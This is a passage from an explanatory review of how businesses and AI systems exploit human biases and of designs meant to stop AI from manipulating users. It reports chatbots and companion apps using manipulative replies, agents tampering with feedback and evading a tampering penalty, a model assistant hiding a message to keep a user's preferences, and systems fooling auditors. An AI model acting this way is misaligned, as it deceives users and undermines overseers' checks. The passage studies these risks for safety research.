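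These results concern attachment and well-being, so they don't show whether the chatbots became better at changing people's minds. But attachment can be profitable without persuasion, and some companion apps use it to keep users who try to leave.

An experiment could separate the effects of knowledge and trust by varying them independently. Several thousand people would use the same assistant for six months, then discuss a harmless question with either that assistant or one that appeared to be new. In both cases, researchers would randomly give the assistant either the person's own conversation history or a stranger's. They would tell it to argue for a position chosen by coin flip and not to mention the history.

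If people's own histories made both assistants much more persuasive, earlier studies probably gave chatbots too little information. If the familiar assistant did better whichever history it had, trust would be the more likely explanation. If neither history nor familiarity made much difference, general skill at persuasion would account for most of the effect. Researchers could test bias models directly by adding a group in which the assistant receives each person's results on tests of framing, anchoring and status quo bias.

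Such an experiment could detect a large benefit but would probably miss a small one. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point benefit. To detect a benefit of 0.43 points, they would need about 34,000 per group.

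## How have businesses profited from known human biases?

Businesses have mostly used fixed tricks that work on many customers at once and don't require a model of any individual, such as contracts that renew automatically, charges that customers overlook, and websites that make it hard to say no. Even so, commerce provides a long record of what happens when people who understand human error can profit from it. Competition has often failed to remove the tricks, and economic theory suggests that data about customers can make some of them more profitable. But some customers learn, and some turn against a business when they notice what it is doing.

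### Contracts for people who overestimate themselves

Gyms profit from their members' optimism. DellaVigna and Malmendier report that gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month, while actual attendance averaged 4.17. The standard monthly fee at two of the clubs they studied was $85. A customer who expects to come 9.5 times thinks she will pay about $9 a visit, less than the $10 she would pay with a ten-visit pass. If she comes 4.17 times, she pays over $20 a visit.

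*Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) shows which contracts earn the most from people who underestimate their self-control problems. It predicts that companies will set a low price per use for exercise and other activities that take effort now and bring benefits later. Suppose a gym that charges $10 a visit makes visits free and raises its monthly fee instead. A customer who expects to make 9.5 visits a month expects to save $95, so she will accept a fee increase of up to that amount. If she still comes only 4.17 times, the gym loses $41.70 in visit charges. It can therefore earn up to $53.30 more a month because she overestimated how often she would go.

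The prediction is the opposite for things people enjoy now and pay for later, such as shopping with a credit card. Customers underestimate how much they will borrow, so a lender can attract them with a free card and make its money from interest.

Automatic renewal exploits a similar mistake, because people overestimate how promptly they will cancel. At the gyms, the annual contract expired unless the member signed up again, while the monthly one continued until the member cancelled in person or in writing. Monthly members paid more for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member almost $200 at $85 a month.

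Pressure from the clubs' sales staff could also explain most of these findings, but not why users overestimated their attendance. Competition doesn't necessarily help such customers, because a rival gym that charged by the visit would look expensive to anyone who expected to come often. Competing gyms may therefore cut their monthly fees but keep the same kind of contract.

### Hidden prices

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) use the example of a hotel room to explain why competitors don't tell everyone when a business hides part of its price. The room costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and room service when they book, but end up spending $20 on them. For simplicity, the example assumes that the extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price of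 the room down to $80.

Now a rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges. Guests who heed the warning can still book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by bringing their own phone or taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. Gabaix and Laibson value this inconvenience at $10.

| Guest | Total cost at the first hotel | Total cost at Transparent |
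|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the extras | $80 + $20 = $100 | $100 |
| Knows about the extras and avoids them | $80 + $10 = $90 | $100 |

Warning guests about the extras would cost the first hotel money and bring Transparent no customers, so neither hotel has a reason to do it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The guests who overlook the extras also subsidize the ones who avoid them.

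The arrangement works only if enough guests are unaware of the extras. If a share $m$ of guests overlook them, the first hotel breaks even with a room price of $100-20m$ dollars. An informed guest's total cost there is $110-20m$ dollars, which is below Transparent's $100 only if $m$ is more than one half. Once most guests know about the extras, honest pricing can attract the informed ones.

Gabaix and Laibson's main real-world example is the inkjet printer. Over a printer's lifetime, the ink cost ten times as much as the printer, but only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Fully rational customers would assume that any price a company hides must be high, so hiding it would backfire.

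### Dark patterns and sludge

Online businesses often exploit biases through the design of their pages. A dark pattern, a term the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010, is an interface design that leads users into choices they would not make if informed and unhurried. One kind, confirmshaming, labels the button for declining an offer with something like "No, I like paying full price". Sludge is needless friction that keeps people from doing what they want, such as a website that lets people open an account on any device but delete it only from a desktop computer. A confusing cancellation page is both sludge and a dark pattern.

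In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that visited about 11,000 popular shopping websites, put products in the cart and went to the checkout. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages and grouped similar passages, which the researchers searched for dark patterns. They found 1,818, on 11.1 percent of the sites. More popular sites were more likely to have them. The true share was probably higher, because the program recorded only text and so missed tricks that depend on colour or layout.

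Many of the dark patterns exploit familiar biases, such as anchoring, framing and the pull of defaults. Others exploit people's tendency to value something more when it seems scarce. Mathur and colleagues found deceptive patterns on 183 sites. A typical one is a "limited-time" discount that restarts whenever the customer reloads the page. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, so a shopkeeper doesn't need to know any psychology to use them.

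In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how well dark patterns work by offering Americans a dubious identity-theft protection service. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody paid and the researchers explained this afterwards.

People in the control group could accept or decline. The mild version marked acceptance as the recommended choice and added extra steps to declining. The aggressive version also made people who kept declining go through several screens about identity theft. People who saw the mild version were more than twice as likely to sign up as the control group, and people who saw the aggressive version were about four times as likely. When dark patterns were present, the price of the service made almost no difference to whether people signed up.

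In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tricks. Hiding information, asking confusing questions and making it hard to refuse all worked well, but messages urging people to act at once did not increase purchases. A business that knows the textbook biases may therefore have to test which tricks work on its own customers.

### The Amazon Prime case

The largest legal case about such designs concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and knowingly making it hard for them to cancel. One button for declining Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which makes declining a paid subscription seem like turning down a gift. Amazon's own documents contained remarks such as "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

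According to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the jury trial began on 22 September 2025 and the parties settled on its fourth day. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that the practices affected 35 million customers, so the refunds come to about $43 each. Amazon must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Two executive defendants pay nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

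Amazon did not concede the allegations and said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law", as Smith (2025) reported in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*. The settlement doesn't show how much Amazon earned from the designs. The FTC's accusations concerned buttons, disclosures and cancellation steps, not predictions about individuals. A company can use such designs without knowing which customers are easily misled, because it can show all of them the same page.

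### What does learning add to a fixed trick?

A sales trick that is the same for every customer is wasted on those who would have bought anyway and may put off those who see through it. In 2014, the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that online businesses can use more effective tricks. As Mathur and colleagues summarize his reasons, an online shop can record how customers behave, it designs everything they see, and it can contact them instead of waiting for them to come in. With enough data, it could look for the moment and the wording that work best on a particular person.

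The same data could also help a shop recommend better products. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, built a mathematical model to find out when customers gain from a platform's data and when they lose. In the model, some bad products are "glossy", meaning they seem good for a while. For example, a bad mobile game might have beautiful graphics and let new players win easily. The platform can use data from similar customers to identify the glossy products, but not to tell which of the others are good. Customers don't realize that the platform knows which products are glossy.

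A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main result. A platform recommends one app to each customer for a year, at $10 a month. Half of its apps are good and worth $20 a month to the customer. The rest are worth nothing, and half of those are glossy. Customers quit a bad app after one month or, if it is glossy, one month after the gloss wears off. Without data, the platform picks an app at random. With data, it can choose a glossy app or a non-glossy one, which has a two-thirds chance of being good.

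| | Gloss lasts 1 month | Gloss lasts 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| More profitable choice with data | An app that isn't glossy | A glossy app |
| Platform's revenue without data | $67.50 | $92.50 |
| Platform's revenue with data | $83.33 | $120 |
| Customer's net benefit without data | $52.50 | $27.50 |
| Customer's net benefit with data | $76.67 | −$120 |

The platform earns more with data in both cases, but the customer gains only if the gloss is short-lived. An app that isn't glossy brings in $83.33 on average, while a glossy one brings in $10 for each month the gloss lasts and $10 for the month after, so recommending glossy apps becomes more profitable once the gloss lasts longer than about seven months. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the researchers' summary for the Brookings Institution, explains that the length of the gloss can also stand for how long customers take to notice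 and correct their mistake.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if gloss lasts long enough, a larger range of products leaves customers worse off, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer. In the example, where a quarter of all apps are glossy, the chance of having at least one glossy app is 44 percent for a platform with two apps and 94 percent for a platform with ten.

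The platform in this model doesn't need to study each customer, because it can learn enough from other people's reactions. This fits the finding that a chatbot gains more from predicting how people respond in general than from a few facts about its listener. But the harm depends on customers not understanding what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any unexpected recommendation as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer profit from its data in this way. The result is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how long gloss lasts in real markets.

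### Chatbots that steer their users

A chatbot can produce dark patterns in its replies without anyone designing a page. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Three of the tested models judged the replies, and human experts checked the judgements. On average, the dark patterns appeared in 48 percent of conversations, ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

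The most common pattern, at 79 percent, was changing the meaning of a text that the user had asked the model to summarize or rephrase. Fostering a false sense of friendship followed at 77 percent. Favouring the developer's own products was less common, at 29 percent, but the rate varied widely by model. GPT-4 did it in 64 percent of the relevant conversations and Claude 3 Haiku in 10 percent.

Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to elicit dark patterns, so these rates don't estimate what ordinary users encounter. One of the six categories, willingness to write harmful content, isn't really a way of steering the user, but excluding it lowers the average only to about 47 percent. Kran and colleagues say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but a test of replies can't distinguish deliberate design from a tendency that emerged in training. All the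 models date from 2024 or earlier.

A current model may steer customers when a business tells it to, but not without that instruction. Li found this pattern in a 2026 test of GPT-6 Sol as a shopping assistant, though the customers were simulated.

Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, have a stronger commercial reason to keep people using them. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when users try to leave. Some say goodbye first, which signals that the app is about to lose their attention. In data from three chatbots, users did this in 11 to 23 percent of conversations, and in more than half of the most engaged ones.

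De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations with six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They report that the apps used an emotionally manipulative tactic in response to 37 percent of farewells. Some replies appealed to guilt about leaving so soon, while others appealed to curiosity, for instance by mentioning a selfie and asking whether the user wanted to see it.

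In experiments with 3,300 American adults, an app's manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. If a developer trained an app to prolong conversations, an annoyed user's reply would therefore count as a success, much as a social media feed can score well by appealing to impulses that people would rather resist.

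The audit can't show how the apps came to behave this way. Developers may have written the tactics into the apps' instructions, or the models may have learned them from users' reactions or from human writing, which contains many reluctant goodbyes. Only learning from users' reactions would be an example of a system discovering for itself how to exploit its users.

### When tricks cost a business money

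Businesses also depend on repeat customers, which gives them a reason to avoid the most obvious tricks. In De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment, manipulative farewells made people say they were more likely to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially if the language was needy or coercive. People who say they will leave an app don't always do so. Gabaix and Laibson mention a related argument by the economists Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff that high prices for extras are partly a mistake by companies that would earn more in the long run from a good reputation.

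But manipulation hurts a company's reputation only if customers notice it. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that aggressive dark patterns provoked a strong backlash while mild ones did not, even though the mild ones more than doubled sign-ups. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the mild ones. A system that learned to maximize revenue over several years might therefore drop the aggressive patterns and keep the mild ones.

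People can also learn about their own weaknesses. *Self-Control at Work* (2015) studied workers who could choose a contract that paid less if they missed a target and no more if they met it. Such a contract makes sense only for someone who wants help with self-control. The workers whose effort rose most as payday approached were more likely to choose it. This link grew stronger with experience, which suggests that workers were learning how much help they needed.

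The gyms showed signs of the same thing. Among members with annual contracts, average attendance was 27 percent higher in the second year, either because people had learned how often they really went or because those who rarely went had not renewed. Annual contracts expired, so members had to decide again whether membership was worth the money. Members whose monthly contracts renewed automatically never had to decide, and their average attendance fell over time.

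## Could AI systems be useful without modelling people?

Some AI systems are already useful without modelling people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't need a model of how people judge or choose. It is much harder to see how a general assistant could do without one, and the leading assistants learn a great deal about people from text that people wrote. Researchers have found ways to keep a chosen subject out of a language model, but they have tested these methods on medicine and biology, not on knowledge of people.

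*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the case for avoiding human models. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory behind safe AI. They were writing about future systems with very general abilities. Almost all the practical work on making such systems safe had them learn from people's choices or approval, and the two wanted more researchers to try approaches that avoid modelling people.

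### Independent audits

Suppose an AI system is meant to design a new city's mass transit. Its developers first test it on made-up cities, some of them quite strange, and its designs and the arguments it gives for them all seem sensible. Should they now let it design the real system?

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the system more if it had no model of humans. If the system has no information about what impresses planners, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it can predict their approval, it may have fitted the design partly to their judgement, which is then no longer an independent check.

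An invented example shows how much an audit can lose. The system can produce good designs for half of all cities and only flawed ones for the rest. Auditors approve 90 percent of good designs and 20 percent of flawed ones, and their verdicts on different designs for the same city are independent.

| How a design reaches the auditors | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|
| The system submits one design and has no model of the auditors | 82% |
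| The developers have it try again after a rejection, up to three times in all | 67% |
| The system writes ten designs and submits one that it correctly predicts the auditors will approve | 53% |

In the last case the audit is nearly useless, because the chance was already 50 percent before it. The middle case shows that avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem, because developers who keep rejecting designs and trying again will also eventually select some that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but expect it to matter less, since developers can repeat an audit only a few times, while a system with a human model can consult that model constantly.

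The reward also affects how much a system misleads people. Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators far less when trained for correctness instead of approval, although they had learned from the same human writing. Developers may therefore be able to keep much of an audit's value by not rewarding approval, even if the system still knows a lot about people.

### Bugs and nearby designs

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that developers may not build quite what they intended. If a bug changes how a system uses its knowledge, the damage depends on what the system knows. For example, if a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, the system would minimize what it should maximize. A system meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, while one with a detailed model of what people value might pursue whatever they would hate most.

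They also consider human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. The earlier formulas for value learning and steering illustrate this because they share one function.

One commenter on the post objected that this argument proves too much. A police department might want a program that predicts which crimes its detectives will solve, so that the detectives can spend their time on those. Nobody would reject the program for being too close in design space to one that plans the perfect crime.

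The objection is fair for a program that only makes predictions. Like the budgeting assistant that only reads old bank statements, it can't affect the behaviour it predicts. The closeness between inference and manipulation is more worrying in a system that also plans and acts, because a small error in its objective could lead it to use its predictions to manipulate people.

Garrabrant later gave a different main reason in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who had led the 2019 work on learning people's planning habits. In the transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant explains that closeness matters because it makes systems hard to tell apart by inspecting their internals. With enough research, inspectors might learn to distinguish a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing one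 that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about people would give inspectors a rule they could enforce.

This version is stronger because it doesn't require a harmless predictor to turn into a manipulator, but it depends on how good inspection methods become. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their misleading models did little better than guessing, which suggests that current methods can't yet make the harder distinction.

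### What a system without human models would lack

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system that doesn't model people might not be very useful. Even if it could prove any theorem or manufacture materials atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use that to improve their lives. They would also have to describe each task precisely, because the system couldn't infer what they meant, and written objectives usually leave out something people care about. For some jobs, the best method may be to copy how people think, and a copy would probably contain information about their preferences.

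Information about people is also hard to exclude. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. The transit system is an especially difficult case because planning one requires predicting where passengers will want to go.

But a system can have some information about people and still be audited independently, as long as it has none about what will convince the auditors. Records of where passengers travel contain little of that. A commenter on the transcript, annxhe, suggested a similar compromise, in which a system has unlimited ability at physical tasks but understands people's social behaviour only as well as a five-year-old does. Nobody has shown how to keep a system at that level, and even a crude model of people can be enough to steer them.

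### Supervising a system teaches it about people

In the conversation that Bensinger published, Shah at first argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. A system that does physics needs little information about people, whoever trains it, while one that does sales needs a lot.

Garrabrant replied that it also depends on what the supervisors judge. If they check only whether an answer is right, their feedback may reveal almost nothing about them. If they also judge how the system reasoned, it has to learn what kinds of reasoning people approve of. Shah agreed and guessed, using made-up numbers, that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system only 1 percent more.

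Shah nevertheless considers supervising a system's reasoning worth the risk. In a later comment, he called losing this supervision the main argument against avoiding human models. Without it, a system would have to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and might arrive at methods that people can't understand or check. Developers therefore have to choose between guiding a system's reasoning, which teaches it about people, and leaving that reasoning unguided.

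Neither thought that systems without human models were likely to be enough. Garrabrant wanted more research on such systems because he was pessimistic about every other plan too, and few people were working on this one. Shah thought that a plan based on human supervision was over a hundred times more likely to succeed. He favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but saw this as mostly separate from technical research.

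### Could a capable system learn about people anyway?

A system that starts without a model of people may develop one. Shah expected a scientific system somewhat more capable than people to be fairly safe, because it couldn't deceive people it knew nothing about. He was much more worried about systems far more capable than people. If such a system had goals of its own, it would probably seek more resources and so have reason to study the outside world, and it could then learn about people quickly. Removing a component that deals with people wouldn't prevent this if the rest of the system can learn any new skill.

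Gurkenglas, an audience member, pointed out that a system able to reason about agents in general might try to attack whoever was running it, even without knowing that people exist. Garrabrant agreed that this kind of reasoning was dangerous, though less so than reasoning about people.

These scenarios involve systems more capable than people, but the same problem arises with simple systems like the sales page that learned which default led to more sales. Any system that interacts with people and is rewarded based on their responses has the data it needs to build a model of them. Developers who want to prevent this therefore have to control what the system does after training as well as what it learns from.

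That would exclude most of the work people now use AI for. Steven Byrnes, another member of the audience, doubted that a system unable to deal with people could compete with others, and asked what it could accomplish. Garrabrant gave the example of better brain-scanning technology, though he didn't know how to get there from systems that solve mathematical problems. Another commenter, PoignardAzur, asked why companies would give up the fastest and cheapest training method. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives.

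### Removing knowledge from a language model

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI systems in computer-generated virtual worlds, where they would be less likely to learn about people than from human text and video. The developers of today's leading models instead used human text, which taught the models a lot about people. Without any special training, Llama could predict choices in psychology experiments almost as well as psychologists' own models.

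Developers can still try to remove selected knowledge from such models. Filtering removes text about a subject before training, while unlearning tries to make a trained model lose what it knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods on medical knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on text from which they had removed individual medical tokens (words or parts of words). The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. It did about as well as random guessing on medical exam questions. Filtering slightly reduced its ability in biology but not in other subjects.

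They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on medical articles. The filtered model needed thirteen times as much of this text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. In *Deep Ignorance*, a larger test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models substantially resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt.

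Suppressing a subject throughout training makes it even harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the ordinary training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, used some of them for a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The paper measured how much medical text a model with about a billion parameters then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

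| Method | Medical text needed, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 |
| Removing medical documents, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Removing medical tokens | 0.23 |
| Removing medical documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 |

The last method was about twenty times as durable as removing documents alone. But two million tokens is only about a hundredth of one percent of the text used to train the model. Many companies probably have more than that in their records of conversations with customers. If someone removed a model's knowledge of people equally well, such a company might be able to restore much of it.

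### Why knowledge of people may be harder to remove

None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of people, which is probably much harder to isolate than medicine. Medical text contains distinctive words that a filter can learn to recognize, but novels, product reviews, emails and arguments about football all show how people hesitate, give in or change their minds. Rathi and Radford recall that an early language model, GPT-2, learned some basic French from short phrases in otherwise English documents. Similarly, filtering out psychology textbooks and marketing guides might leave a model with most of its knowledge of people.

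A stricter filter would remove a lot of useful text. Every method did some damage to knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine in these tests. The areas closest to knowledge about people include history, economics, fiction and ordinary conversation, which a general assistant needs. Users would also tell the assistant about themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues' result suggests that it could use that information.

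Even if the removal succeeded, the system might still influence people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 model on persuasion tasks. In a tightly controlled task that required reasoning about the other person's beliefs and wishes, o3 did worse than people. In two more realistic experiments, it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, while appealing less to the listener's state of mind. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims, a skill that a filter for psychology would not remove.

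Researchers could test the proposal directly by removing text about persuasion, bias and decision-making from a model's training data, then measuring how well the model predicted people's choices, how strongly it could influence them and what else it could no longer do. If it became much worse at predicting and influencing people's choices but remained a competent assistant, the proposal would look far more practical.

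### Narrow scientific systems

The proposal works best for systems that learn from scientific data instead of human text. Developers already filter biological data too. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

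These filters are meant to prevent the misuse of biology, but the systems also come close to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. Their training data contains hardly anything about how people judge or choose, and a laboratory can check a predicted protein shape by experiment, without relying on an expert's judgement. A general assistant has no such test for most of what it does, and it can't avoid learning about its users, so its developers can only try to control how it uses what it learns.

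## Can a model of people be used to infer their wishes but not to influence them?

In principle, a model of people can largely be used to infer their wishes without being used to influence them, but the evidence comes mostly from small simulations. Several designs let a system keep its model of people but calculate its reward differently, so that changing a person's mind doesn't increase the reward. The system may still change minds by accident, and some of the designs require it to predict what the person would have wanted without its influence.

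*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the problem. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to do whatever raises the satisfaction they report. It could learn to change the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose such an assistant plans two Saturdays for a user, who rates each one out of 10. She likes hiking, but good hikes are hard to plan. The assistant can spend the first Saturday persuading her that it's nicer to stay in and watch television, which is easy to arrange. The ratings are invented for this example.

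| | Her rating now | Her rating once persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| A hike | 6 | 2 |
| A day of television | 3 | 9 |
| A day of persuasion | 4 | none |

Two hikes earn 12 points in total, while persuasion followed by television earns 13, so an assistant that maximizes her total satisfaction will persuade her.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Designers can look for such incentives by following the arrows in a causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a system can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from the system's action to that thing, and from that thing to the system's reward. In the example, arrows lead from what the assistant does on the first Saturday to the user's preferences, and from her preferences to her second rating.

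If the diagram is correct and contains no such path, the system can't earn more by changing her preferences, however capable it is. If there is a path, using it may or may not earn more. For example, if she rated the day of persuasion 2 instead of 4, persuading her would earn only 11 points, and the assistant would earn more by planning two hikes.

The assistant affects its user whenever they talk, so designers can't remove the arrow from its actions to her mind in the real world and can only change how they calculate the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts, rather than for actual clicks. Under a similar rule, our assistant would get 3 points for a day of television even after persuading her. Persuasion could then earn it 10 points at most.

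The separate model has to describe the user as she was before the system influenced her. If its training data includes clicks from people whom earlier posts had won over, the model will reward the same influence again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how people would respond to each post on its own. But any fixed model goes out of date when the user changes for reasons of her own.

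### Planning with the current estimate

An assistant can keep updating its estimate of what the user wants without gaining anything by changing it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a rule that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. At each step $k$, the system judges all future events $s_t$ by its current reward estimate $R_k$. It therefore maximizes

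$$\sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t)$$

On the first Saturday, the assistant values next week's television at 3 points. The rule prevents its future estimate from affecting the reward, so it has no reason to persuade her. If she changes her mind anyway, the assistant will use the new estimate the following week.

One of the rule's two versions gives the assistant a reason to keep the user from changing her mind. Suppose a friend is about to visit and will persuade her to prefer television. The assistant could hide the friend's message, but it would lose 1 point for doing so.

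One version takes into account that its estimate will change. It calculates that after the visit it will plan a day of television, which it currently values at 3. The visit would give it 6 + 3 = 9 points, while hiding the message would give it 6 + 6 − 1 = 11, so it hides the message. The other version plans as if it would always use its current estimate. It expects 12 points from leaving the message alone and 11 from hiding it, so it doesn't hide the message.

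Everitt and colleagues do not always prefer one version over the other. The first protects the system's goal from accidental changes, while the second lets people correct it. But a system that ignores future changes does not prepare for them, so the assistant might book a year of nonrefundable hiking trips for someone who is likely to lose interest.

The proof assumes that the reward estimate affects the world only through the system's own actions. That may be roughly true of a number stored in software, but a user's actual preferences affect what she does, so an assistant can still change her behaviour by influencing her mind. If it estimates that she wants to hike but she feels like staying in bed, it can get more reward by talking her into going.

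### Asking what the user would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain their counterfactual fix with an envelope. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize whatever reward function the envelope contains an hour from now. The agent can write one that is easy to maximize and put it in. If the agent must instead maximize the reward function that someone would have put there had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own is useless, because doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

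Formally, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$. For each possible environment $\mu$, the system works out which histories $h$ would have followed from that policy, and what it would have learned from them about the reward function $R$:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, because the system's actions can no longer affect the goal it learns. Suppose the default is that the assistant leaves the user to plan her own weekends. The assistant then has to predict what she would have wanted on the second Saturday under that default. If her friend would have won her over anyway, it plans a day of television. If only the assistant's own persuasion would have changed her mind, it plans a hike.

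Armstrong and colleagues tested the fix in the grid world with the two parents. When each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It scored 5.2 by its own measure but only 2.45 by the mother's answers, which the researchers treated as correct. The counterfactual learner walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0. But her answer was correct only because the researchers had chosen walking to her as the default policy. The choice of default also determines which influences count with real users.

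The fix can also make a system ignore what its user says. Suppose the assistant takes her climbing and she asks for more of it. If she would never have tried climbing without the assistant, the default version of her has no such wish. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe this risk and add that a system may still have a reason to get information by unwelcome means, such as interrogating its user.

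### Rating an action that the assistant did not take

Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, which leaves the user's mind in the calculation but separates the action that might influence her from the action she rates. The assistant draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks her how much she would approve of the other. Training then makes the assistant more or less likely to choose the action she rated, depending on her rating.

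Suppose a day of persuasion puts her in such a good mood that she rates everything 5 points higher. In ordinary training, persuasion would get 4 + 5 = 9 points and beat a hike's 6. With decoupled approval, her good mood raises the rating of whichever action the assistant happens to ask about, so hikes stay 2 points ahead on average. The method stops an action from systematically biasing its own feedback.

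Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move.

| Training method | Games with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
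| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

With the penalty, the agent learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from using approval, an advance judgment of an action's long-term value, which lets training optimize one step at a time. Separating the two actions reduced tampering further, to the level of an agent that couldn't benefit from it. In a second version with a different learning algorithm, separating them reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

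The approval in these tests came from a neural network trained on the game's true rewards, so it was far more reliable than a person's would be. The proof also requires tampering to change all ratings by the same amount, which persuasion usually doesn't do. Suppose a day of persuasion makes her rate *further persuasion* 5 points higher but doesn't change her rating of hikes. If the assistant persuades her a share $q$ of the time, she rates persuasion $4+5q$ on average. When $q$ is above 40 percent, this exceeds the 6 points she gives a hike, and training favours persuasion. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method can still work when such actions are rare enough.

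### Leaving the user's changed mind out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show that several of these methods are special cases of one idea. Designers first mark part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as delicate, meaning they can't say what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. The designers then calculate the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

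Suppose the user's state of mind is $z_a$ after action $a$ and $z_0$ after the default. The assistant maximizes $r(a, z_0)$ instead of $r(a, z_a)$. This removes every path by which its action could affect the reward through her mind, including the path through her behaviour, which planning with the current estimate leaves open. The assistant gains no reward from talking her out of bed, because the reward is calculated using the state of mind she would have had if it hadn't talked to her.

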